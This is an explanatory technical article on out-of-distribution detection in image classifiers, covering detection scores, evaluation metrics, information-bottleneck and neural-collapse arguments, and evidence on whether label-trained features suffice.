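# Why networks trained only for labels can miss out-of-distribution inputs, and the case for weakly label-related features

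## What does an out-of-distribution detector read from a classifier?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a trained model did not come from the distribution that produced its training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so a network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network may do so with high confidence if the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives a more serious example, in which a car built for the European market meets a Chinese traffic sign.

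Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). Most detectors use a label-trained network, meaning a classifier trained only to predict the labels of ID data, so they have only the information that this training keeps. Zhao and Cao (2022), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that it keeps too little. Their example is a network that recognises dogs by the head and ignores the body. The head is a strongly label-related feature because the network relies on it. The body also carries evidence about the class, but the network can predict the label without it, so it is a weakly label-related feature. The network then mistakes an unfamiliar object with a dog-like head for a dog. The question is whether training for labels really discards what detection needs, and whether learning features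 like the body would restore it.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier works in stages. A stack of layers turns the pixels into a vector of numbers, $z$, known as the penultimate features because only one layer follows. In ResNet-18, a common small image network, $z$ has 512 entries. The last layer takes a weighted sum of those entries for each class $c$ and adds a constant, which gives one number per class, the logit $f_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

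$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and rabbit, and some input produces the logits 8, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 2981, 7.4 and 2.7, so the top probability is 2981 / 2991, or about 0.997. Any input that produces these logits gets the same probability, whether it is a photograph of a cat or of an aeroplane. Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the listed classes and leaves no share for "none of these".

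The exponential in the softmax turns a modest lead in the logits into a very large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

Each stage also limits the information a detector can use. With ten classes, ResNet-18 reduces 512 features to ten logits, so many different feature vectors produce the same logits, and a detector that uses only the logits cannot tell those vectors apart. Likewise, if two images have the same penultimate features, a detector that uses only those features cannot separate them.

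### Four scores

A post-hoc detector scores each input using a trained network's outputs or features, without retraining the network. It accepts the input as ID if the score clears a threshold and otherwise flags it as OOD. For the four scores below, a higher value means a more familiar input.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c$$

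They found that OOD inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than ID inputs, so ranking inputs by top probability can be useful even where the probability is misleading. They did not claim that top probability accurately measures confidence, and the noise experiment is evidence against that.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, skips the division in softmax and keeps the logarithm of its denominator. At the usual temperature setting of one it is

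$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{f_j}$$

For the logits 8, 2 and 1, the energy score is 8.003. Subtracting 6 from each logit gives 2, −4 and −5, which leaves the top probability at 0.997 but lowers the energy score to 2.003. The energy score changes because, unlike softmax, it depends on the overall level of the logits. The two scores are related by $\log S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c f_c - S_{\text{energy}}$. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

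Mahalanobis distance goes back a step, to the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features spread around those means. The score is

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

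The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance from an input's features to the closest class mean, with each direction rescaled by the spread of the training features. Moving away from the mean in a direction where those features hardly vary lowers the score more than moving equally far in a direction where they vary a lot. The score can be computed the same way at any layer, and Lee and colleagues also combine scores from several layers.

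The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption statistically and rejected it, so they measure distance to actual training examples instead. They scale every penultimate feature vector to length one, $\hat z = z/\lVert z\rVert$, and find the $k$-th closest training vector, $\hat z_{(k)}$:

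$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert$$

For CIFAR-10 they use $k = 50$. Scaling to length one means that only the direction of the feature vector counts.

MSP and the energy score use the logits, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance use the penultimate features. Krumpl et al. (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, note that standard post-hoc methods use the output, the penultimate layer or both and ignore earlier layers, though multi-layer versions exist.

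### Measuring a detector

Papers on OOD detection often report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. It is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

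For example, of 20 photographs of cats and dogs, one might score 0.60, nine 0.90 and ten 0.99, while four photographs of aeroplanes score 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. AUROC is the share of the 80 possible animal and aeroplane pairs in which the animal scores higher. All 20 animals score higher than the first aeroplane, 19 score higher than the second, 19 higher than the third and 10 higher than the fourth, so AUROC is 68/80, or 85%. A threshold of 0.90 accepts 19 of the 20 animals (95%) and one of the four aeroplanes, so FPR95 is 25%.

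Papers do not agree on what FPR95 means. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some authors treat ID inputs as the "positive" class and others treat OOD inputs that way. Under the second convention, the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake. In the example above, catching at least 95% of the four aeroplanes means catching all four, so the threshold has to rise past 0.95, which also flags ten of the 20 animals. FPR95 is then 50% instead of 25%, while AUROC is 85% under either convention.

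Even versions of the same benchmark can differ in which class they treat as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022) uses ID inputs, whereas Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, use OOD inputs. Zhao and Cao call FPR95 "the true negative rate at 95%", but describe it as the probability that an OOD input is mistaken for ID, which is the definition given above. Lee and colleagues report an actual true negative rate, the share of OOD inputs rejected at that threshold. It equals 100% minus FPR95, so higher is better.

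AUROC and FPR95 can also give quite different impressions of the same detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, on a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the OOD set. The AUROC was a respectable 89.9%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images, the detector also accepted 51% of the house numbers.

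Sun and colleagues compared all four scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 labels, against five sets of OOD images. Their FPR95 figures, in per cent, include these:

| Score | What it reads | House numbers | Places and scenes | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | logits, through softmax | 59.7 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Energy | logits | 54.4 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis | features | 9.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
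| Nearest neighbour | direction of the features | 28.0 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

Scores that use features do better on average, but the variation across datasets within a row matters at least as much. Mahalanobis distance detects nearly all the house numbers but misses most of the scenes, where plain MSP does better. Zhang and colleagues, with results for nearly 40 methods, also found that no method was best on every dataset.

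Access to the features doesn't help if the network never learned to tell out-of-distribution inputs from its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

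"A different distribution" can mean two things. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training, like the aeroplane. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the conditions change. Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, while $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given the input, stays fixed. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The classifier should label such inputs rather than reject them because, as Zhang and colleagues put it, a blurry dog is still a dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applies the same reasoning to medical scans from a hospital that contributed no training data. The argument about weakly label-related features concerns new classes, so OOD will usually mean an input whose true class is not among the training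 classes.

New classes vary in how much they resemble the old ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count other collections of everyday objects as near OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far OOD. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied photo classes, they found no clean way to separate near from far by meaning, so they sorted datasets by how poorly existing detectors had done on them. Near-OOD datasets for ImageNet are therefore harder by definition, and detectors' worse performance on them is not a separate finding.

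When the training data are narrow, it matters more whether an OOD input is in-domain or out-of-domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give the example of a classifier trained on satellite images of residential and industrial land. A satellite image of a forest or a river is in-domain OOD because it shows an unseen class in the same kind of picture, while a handwritten digit is out-of-domain OOD because it is a different kind of picture. If the training set consists of X-rays, the usual near and far test sets are both out-of-domain, so neither shows how a detector would handle an X-ray of an unfamiliar disease. To test in-domain detection, Yang and colleagues hold out a third of a dataset's classes and use them as the OOD set.

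An OOD input need not be extreme in any respect. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) use a simple example to distinguish OOD detection from the older problem of finding outliers. The training data follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the OOD data follow a much narrower bell curve with the same centre. The OOD points therefore fall where the training data are densest, and a perfect model of the training density assigns them a higher density, on average, than it assigns the training data.

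### Entropy and mutual information

Arguments about what a network keeps or discards need a measure of information. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label $Y$ with probabilities $p(y)$ it is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

in bits. If cats and dogs are equally common, the label has an entropy of one bit; if every picture shows a cat, it has none. Entropy can also serve as a detection score, as Zhang and Wischik describe, by flagging inputs whose predicted probabilities have high entropy. The logits 8, 2 and 1 would pass easily, with an entropy of about 0.035 bits when three classes allow up to 1.58.

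Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Between an input $X$ and its label it is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy left in the label once the input is known. Conditional mutual information asks what $X$ still adds for someone who already knows a third quantity $Z$, such as the network's features:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$$

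If this is zero, $Z$ has kept all the information the input contains about the label. Zhao and Cao reason in these terms, as do Yang and colleagues. Both groups start from the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping what predicts the label while compressing the rest of the input.

The two measures can differ, as the dog's head and body show. Suppose half the training photographs show cats and half show dogs, and either the head or the body alone is enough to tell them apart. Each then shares one bit of information with the label. Given the head, however, the body shares zero bits, because the head already determines the label. A property common to every image, such as being an X-ray in a set of X-rays, is called label-independent because it never varies and so shares zero bits with the label by either measure.

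All of these quantities are averages over the distribution that produced the training data. Among real cats and dogs, the body is redundant once the head is known. But an object from outside that distribution can combine a dog-like head with a body that belongs to neither animal, and the zero computed on the training photographs does not account for such objects.

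## What does training for labels keep, and what does it discard?

A classifier usually trains on the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training images, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Any feature that helps raise $p_y$ lowers the loss. Other information that the features record about an image doesn't affect the loss.

### Three kinds of feature

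In a toy dataset, again half cats and half dogs, the head always matches the label, but the body matches it in only 90% of the images of each class. The other cats are stocky and the other dogs are slender. Every image is a photograph, so the medium never varies.

The head still provides the full bit of information about the label, so the body still adds nothing once the head is known. A dog-like body now makes "dog" only 90% likely, which leaves $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$ bits of uncertainty, so the body alone provides 0.531 bits.

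| Feature | Kind | Bits about the label | Bits added once the head is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | strongly label-related | 1 | 0 |
| Body | weakly label-related | 0.531 | 0 |
| Medium | label-independent | 0 | 0 |

### The smallest sufficient representation

A representation $Z$ of the input $X$ is sufficient for the label if the input has nothing more to add, that is, if $I(X;Y\mid Z)=0$. The whole image is sufficient, trivially. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, define a minimal sufficient representation as one that can be computed from any other sufficient representation. They also split what $Z$ records about the input into two parts:

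$$I(X;Z) = \underbrace{I(Z;Y)}_{\text{predictive}} + \underbrace{I(X;Z\mid Y)}_{\text{superfluous}}$$

The information bottleneck principle turns this into an objective. It looks for the $Z$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how many bits of storage a bit about the label is worth. For the toy dataset, with $\beta = 2$:

| What $Z$ keeps | Bits stored | Predictive | Superfluous | Loss |
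|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Body | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | −0.062 |
| Head | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Head and body | 1.469 | 1 | 0.469 | −0.531 |

The head alone has the lowest loss, and the same holds for any $\beta$ above 1. No sufficient representation can be smaller, because it has to hold one bit about the label and the head takes up exactly one bit. Adding the medium to any row would change nothing, since a constant takes no bits to store.

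Heads and bodies usually go together, so keeping only the head still preserves 0.531 bits about the body. The missing 0.469 bits are about whether this animal's body matches its head, which a detector would need to know to flag a dog-like head on the wrong body. Losing them doesn't hurt the classifier in the toy case. Zhao and Cao instead assume that label-trained features also discard some information about the label.

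### The domain feature collapse theorem

Yang and colleagues, in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a general version of this result for training sets that come from one domain, such as X-rays. They divide the input into class features $X_y$ and domain features $X_d$. The domain features may vary from image to image, as the grain of an X-ray does, but they always indicate the same domain. The proof needs four assumptions:

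- $X_y$ and $X_d$ are independent.
- The class features alone determine the label. (The theorem as stated lets the label depend on both, but the proof in the appendix assumes this.)
- $Z$ is a deterministic function of the input and is sufficient for the label.
- $Z$ minimises the information bottleneck loss.

The conclusion is that $I(X_d;Z)=0$, so the representation holds zero bits about the domain features.

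The proof compares entropies. Since the input determines $Z$, the stored information $I(X;Z)$ is simply the entropy $H(Z)$. Every sufficient $Z$ has the same predictive information, $H(Y)$, so the one with the lowest loss is the one with the lowest entropy. A $Z$ that encodes the label and nothing else has entropy $H(Y)$, and no sufficient $Z$ can go below that. For any other candidate, the chain rule of mutual information gives

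$$H(Z) = I(X_y;Z) + I(X_d;Z\mid X_y)$$

The first term is at least $H(Y)$. Because $X_d$ and $X_y$ are independent, the second is at least $I(X_d;Z)$. Any domain information in $Z$ therefore raises the entropy above the minimum, which rules out the candidate.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with Barney, a purple cartoon character. A model might label him a dinosaur because colour never helped it tell its training classes apart.

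The theorem is about label-independent features, so it doesn't apply to the dog's body as a whole, but it does apply to whether the body matches the head. In the toy dataset, one body in ten fails to match, whichever animal the head shows, so whether they match is independent of both the head and the label. Yang, Yu and Desell had already proved the result for any input made of two independent parts when one part alone determines the training task. If the head is one part and the match is the other, the smallest sufficient representation holds zero bits about the match. They were studying networks trained without labels, which can lose the class features instead.

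Real networks may compress less than this, as Yang and colleagues accept, particularly if they have many spare parameters and little regularisation. For partial compression they use Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess one variable from another. Let $D$ be the domain of an input, $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of possible domains, and $P_e$ the probability of guessing the domain wrongly from the features. Then

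$$H_b(P_e) + P_e \log_2(|\mathcal{D}|-1) \ge H(D) - I(D;Z)$$

where $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. With two equally common domains the second term vanishes and $H(D)$ is one bit. If the features carry 0.1 bits about the domain, at least 31.6% of guesses will be wrong. With 0.5 bits the minimum is 11%, and an error rate of 1% requires at least 0.92 bits. A little surviving domain information is therefore not much use to a detector.

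By this inequality, good detection proves that the features carry domain information, but poor detection may just mean that the detector uses them badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their experiments on eleven single-domain datasets do not measure $I(X_d;Z)$ directly.

The theorem alone also doesn't justify this use of Fano's inequality, which requires a mixture of domains, such as X-rays and handwritten digits. The theorem is about the training distribution, which has only one domain. $D$ is therefore constant, and $I(D;Z)$ is zero for every representation, including a perfect copy of the image. Extending the theorem's conclusion to handwritten digits requires a further assumption about how the network treats inputs unlike those it trained on.

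### A linear network with weight decay

Weight decay can supply that assumption. It is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and most image classifiers train with it. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, work through a linear case. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is $x = ya + s$, where $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The features are $z = Ax$, and training minimises

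$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top A x}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert A\rVert_F^2\right)$$

where $w$ holds the weights of the last layer and $\lVert A\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$.

Split each row of $A$ into a part along $a$ and a part perpendicular to it, so that $A = A_\parallel + A_\perp$. The exponent depends on the margin

$$y\,w^\top A x = w^\top A_\parallel a + y\,w^\top A_\parallel s + y\,w^\top A_\perp s$$

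Only the last term involves $A_\perp$. Suppose the perpendicular part of $s$ averages zero for every label and every variation along $a$. Then the last term adds noise to the margin without changing its average. Because $\log(1+e^{-t})$ is convex, this noise can only raise the expected loss. Setting $A_\perp$ to zero removes the noise and reduces the penalty, so the best solution has $A_\perp = 0$.

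Shifting an input by $\delta$, perpendicular to $a$, changes its features by $A\delta = 0$. However large the shift, MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance give the shifted input the same score as the original if they use only these features or the logits computed from them.

The condition on $s$ matters, but the paper's short derivation leaves it out. Suppose an X-ray's exposure brightens both a lesion and an empty corner of the picture. The corner's brightness is independent of the label, but subtracting it from the lesion's brightness removes noise, so the best linear network gives the corner a non-zero weight.

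A linear network with weight decay doesn't discard the body either; it uses both head and body. If the weight on the body is zero, raising it slightly adds almost nothing to the penalty but increases the average margin, because the body matches the label 90% of the time. The linear case therefore doesn't explain why a deep network would ignore the body.

### Neural collapse

Deep networks can end up with a similar geometry, called neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Late in training, the penultimate features of each class gather at the class mean. The class means spread out until they are all equally far apart, so any three form an equilateral triangle. The weight vectors of the final layer line up with those means.

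Subtracting the overall average from the means of $C$ classes leaves vectors that span at most $C-1$ directions. These directions form the class subspace, and the part of a feature vector outside it is the residual. A fully collapsed ResNet-18 with ten classes would use nine of its 512 feature dimensions. In the toy dataset, full collapse would put every dog at the same point whatever its body looked like, which is the geometric form of the smallest sufficient representation.

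Yang and colleagues checked how far this happens by training ResNet-50 networks, which have 2,048 penultimate features, on eight narrow datasets. They measured effective rank, which equals $k$ when the features spread evenly over $k$ directions and is lower when the spread is uneven. They also measured the share of variance within classes, which full collapse would reduce to zero.

| Dataset | Training classes | Training images | Effective rank | Variance within classes |
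|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 46,650 | 5.2 | 0.9% |
| Food | 67 | 50,250 | 65.3 | 2.0% |
| Fashion | 7 | 31,500 | 6.2 | 2.8% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 14,625 | 8.1 | 6.5% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 108,060 | 5.3 | 7.2% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 2,307 | 4.5 | 65.1% |
| Waste | 6 | 2,310 | 79.0 | 77.2% |
| Rocks | 5 | 1,245 | 307.9 | 89.5% |

The networks came close to full collapse on the first five datasets, but not on rocks and waste. The paper attributes this difference to the variety of images within each rock and waste class, which it says a network can't discard without losing cues it needs for classification.

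That may be right, but the three datasets with the most variance left within classes are also the three smallest. All the networks trained for 300 passes through the data in batches of 256, or roughly 1,500 weight updates for rocks and 55,000 for colon tissue. Neural collapse appears late in training, so the networks for the small datasets may have stopped too early to reach it. These measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations.

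### Why the head and not the body?

If the head and the body both match the label every time, the information bottleneck doesn't determine which one a network keeps. That must depend on how networks learn, and research on simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions, suggests that they usually learn the easier cue.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that cue alone. A linear cue, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, needs one piece, while a "slab" cue, in which the classes alternate in bands along a line, needs more. They proved that a network with one hidden layer, given one cue of each type and some noise, learns to rely on the linear cue, while its weights on the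 slab cue hardly move from their random starting values.

They then tested larger networks on images made of two halves. One class paired a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Either half is enough to classify nearly every image, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But the four standard architectures they trained on the combined images all used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles between test images left the logits essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance.

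Networks can learn an easier cue even when a harder one predicts the labels better. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave fully connected networks a linear cue that could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, along with several slab cues that could each classify all of them. The networks relied on the linear cue and scored about 95% on test data. When the linear cue was removed, the same kind of network learned the slab cues and scored 100%.

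For OOD detection, the digit corresponds to the head and the vehicle to the body. Shah and colleagues warned that methods which look for distribution shift in logits or softmax probabilities may fail for this reason. However, they designed their datasets to make the bias visible, and they only conjectured that it matters more widely.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images of coloured, textured shapes, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to see which properties it could recover. When two properties predicted the label equally well, one was always much easier to recover after training. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in an untrained network. Sometimes training made the less recoverable property harder to recover than it had been at the start, even though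 that property predicted the label perfectly.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) makes "easier" more precise by separating a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. Hermann and colleagues built inputs from two cues and amplified one of them. Networks relied on the amplified cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was the less predictive of the two. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it, and greater depth made it stronger.

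A feature's availability can depend simply on its size. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object, even when the smaller one's colour predicted the label better. So a dog's body might well be more available than its head. The head and body are only illustrations, and it takes experiments to find which feature a real network relies on.

Parts of this now have theoretical support. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the proofs to classes that no straight boundary can separate, for networks that start from very small weights. It also raised the possibility that training to a very small loss strengthens the bias.

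Predictivity and availability are hard to separate in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability increased with its correlation to the label. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another one.

### Do trained networks really compress?

The information bottleneck argument assumes that training minimises $I(X;Z)$ as well as the prediction error. As *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out, the loss that networks actually minimise contains no compression term. The case for compression was therefore mostly empirical. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that layers gained information about both input and label in a short first phase of training, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase.

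Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018. According to the review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), they traced the second phase to the activation function, the non-linear step applied to each unit's output. Networks compressed when they used tanh, which flattens out at both ends. With ReLU, which flattens out only at one end and is more common in image classifiers, only the final layer compressed, and that layer still used a function flat at both ends.

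Later papers disagreed about whether compression occurs during training. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh activations, but noted that other researchers had found one by estimating mutual information differently. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes work on networks with added noise, in which compression did occur and came from features clustering together. A 2023 review, *To Compress or Not to Compress*, still called the results inconsistent.

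Mutual information is a poor measure of compression in a network without noise. If every training image produces a slightly different feature vector, the vector identifies the image exactly. For 50,000 different images, each equally likely, $I(X;Z)$ is $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 15.6 bits, however tightly the vectors cluster. Rounding the features before estimating $I(X;Z)$ merges neighbouring vectors, which lowers the estimate and makes the network appear to compress.

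In the toy dataset, if a mismatched body moves a dog's feature vector by 0.001, the exact features keep all 1.469 bits. Rounding them to the nearest 0.01 leaves only the head's single bit, as long as the shift doesn't cross a rounding boundary. Neural collapse is clustering of this kind. Unless the collapse is complete, it makes the differences within a class very small without removing them.

Hermann and Lampinen's results also suggest that training for labels discards only some of the information unrelated to the label. When they trained networks to classify one property of an image, a linear classifier recovered properties unrelated to the label less accurately than it did from an untrained network, but still better than chance.

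### Inputs the network never saw

Even perfect compression on the training data doesn't determine how a network responds to new inputs. For example, two networks trained on photographs could compute $z = \text{head}$ and $z = \text{head} + 5 \times \text{medium}$, where the medium is 0 for a photograph and 1 for a drawing. On photographs, the two are identical. Both are sufficient and as small as possible, and both have zero mutual information with the medium. Given a drawing, the first produces the features of an ordinary cat or dog, while the second produces a value far from any in training, which a distance-based detector would easily catch.

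We can't predict which network training will produce from the theorem, which applies equally to both, or from the cross-entropy loss. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so a weight whose input is always 0 during training has a gradient of 0. Without weight decay, the weight keeps its random starting value, and the network responds to drawings because of that value. Weight decay shrinks the weight towards zero by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

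Shah and colleagues' shuffled images give some direct evidence that trained networks fail in the way Zhao and Cao's example describes. No training image showed a handwritten zero above a truck, yet the networks' logits for that combination were essentially the same as for a zero above a car. However, the networks had seen trucks in training, and the test covered logits, not penultimate features.

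More encouragingly for OOD detection, Yang and colleagues found that OOD inputs had a larger average residual than ID inputs in 28 of 30 training splits on the six datasets with an effective rank close to the number of classes, and in all ten splits for rocks and waste. Their proof that distance-based scores fail requires the residual to be negligible for both ID and OOD inputs, but collapse of the training features guarantees this only for ID inputs.

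## Are features learned from labels enough in practice?

Features learned from labels are enough on many standard benchmarks. Networks trained only for labels detect a wide range of unfamiliar inputs, and better classifiers have often been better detectors. The best-known evidence comes from a closely related task, open-set recognition, in which a model labels images from its training classes and flags images from any other class.

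### Better classifiers, better detectors

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that stronger classifiers tend to be better at open-set recognition, even though their features fit the training classes closely. They trained small networks on some of a dataset's classes and used the remaining classes as unknowns. For CIFAR-10, they trained on six classes and held out four. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they trained on 20 and held out 180. Across several datasets and three training methods, accuracy on the training classes and AUROC on the unknowns had a correlation of 0.95.

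Some of that correlation may come from pooling datasets of different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easier to classify than TinyImageNet photographs, and unseen digits are also easier to detect. A better test is to keep the dataset fixed and improve the classifier, which Vaze and colleagues did too. They trained for longer, varied the training images more and used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over five ways of splitting the classes:

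| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline, MSP | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| Improved training, MSP | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| Improved training, largest logit | 93.6 | 83.0 |
| Improved training, ARPL + CS | 93.9 | 82.5 |

Most of the gain came from better training, and little came from changing the score. ARPL + CS is a specialised method that generates artificial unknowns during training. With the same training improvements, ARPL + CS and the largest logit had average results within 0.03 points of each other over six benchmarks.

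Vaze and colleagues then tested ImageNet models on classes from a larger version of the dataset. They chose 1,000 unseen classes close in meaning to the training classes (the "Hard" set) and 1,000 more distant ones (the "Easy" set). Across a range of architectures, accuracy correlated with AUROC at 0.88 on the Hard set and 0.63 on the Easy set. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00.

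Their explanation is that more accurate classifiers are better calibrated. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80%. Minimising cross-entropy on unlimited data produces a calibrated classifier, so a network closer to this ideal should give more trustworthy probabilities. But calibration concerns only inputs from the training distribution. A network can be perfectly calibrated on images of cats and dogs and still classify an aeroplane as one of them with a probability of 0.99.

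Another possible explanation is that harder classification tasks require more features. A network that only separates cats from dogs can ignore the body, but ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and the body helps to tell a greyhound from a dachshund. Yang and colleagues similarly argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that almost no domain features are independent of the class in a dataset as varied as ImageNet. If this explanation is right, label-trained features should be more useful for detection when the training data are more varied.

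Recent results on varied datasets are often strong. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 95.5% accuracy, and its energy score reached an average AUROC of 94.5% on six other datasets. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) report results for ViM, a detector that combines the logits with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training features. With one ImageNet network, ViM reached an AUROC of 99.3% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, but 76.5% on SSB-hard, the hard set that Vaze and colleagues built.

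### When higher accuracy stops helping

ResNets differ mainly in size, so the near-perfect correlations among them may reflect the benefit of larger networks. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept the architecture fixed. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD datasets, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods.

The original ResNet-50 training method gives 76.19% accuracy. Up to that level, detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above it, the correlation was −0.082, and across all 56 networks it was 0.04. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but the fall is very slight on average. The rise is hard to interpret because most of the networks below 76% were trained adversarially, using images altered to fool the network. Adversarial training lowers accuracy, but it also changes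 the features in other ways.

Still, some training methods that raise accuracy clearly harm detection. One is mixup, which trains on blends of two images and blends their labels to match. Krumpl and colleagues found that heavy regularisation of this kind compresses the feature space and narrows the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, mixup raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8% but cut the energy score's average AUROC on the six other datasets from 94.5% to 83.5%. On open-set benchmarks, where the unknowns are more like the training classes, the energy score's AUROC barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.6%.

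Wang and colleagues found that accuracy and detection were positively related on small datasets and negatively related on large ones. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the conflicting reports come from looking at different parts of the same curve.

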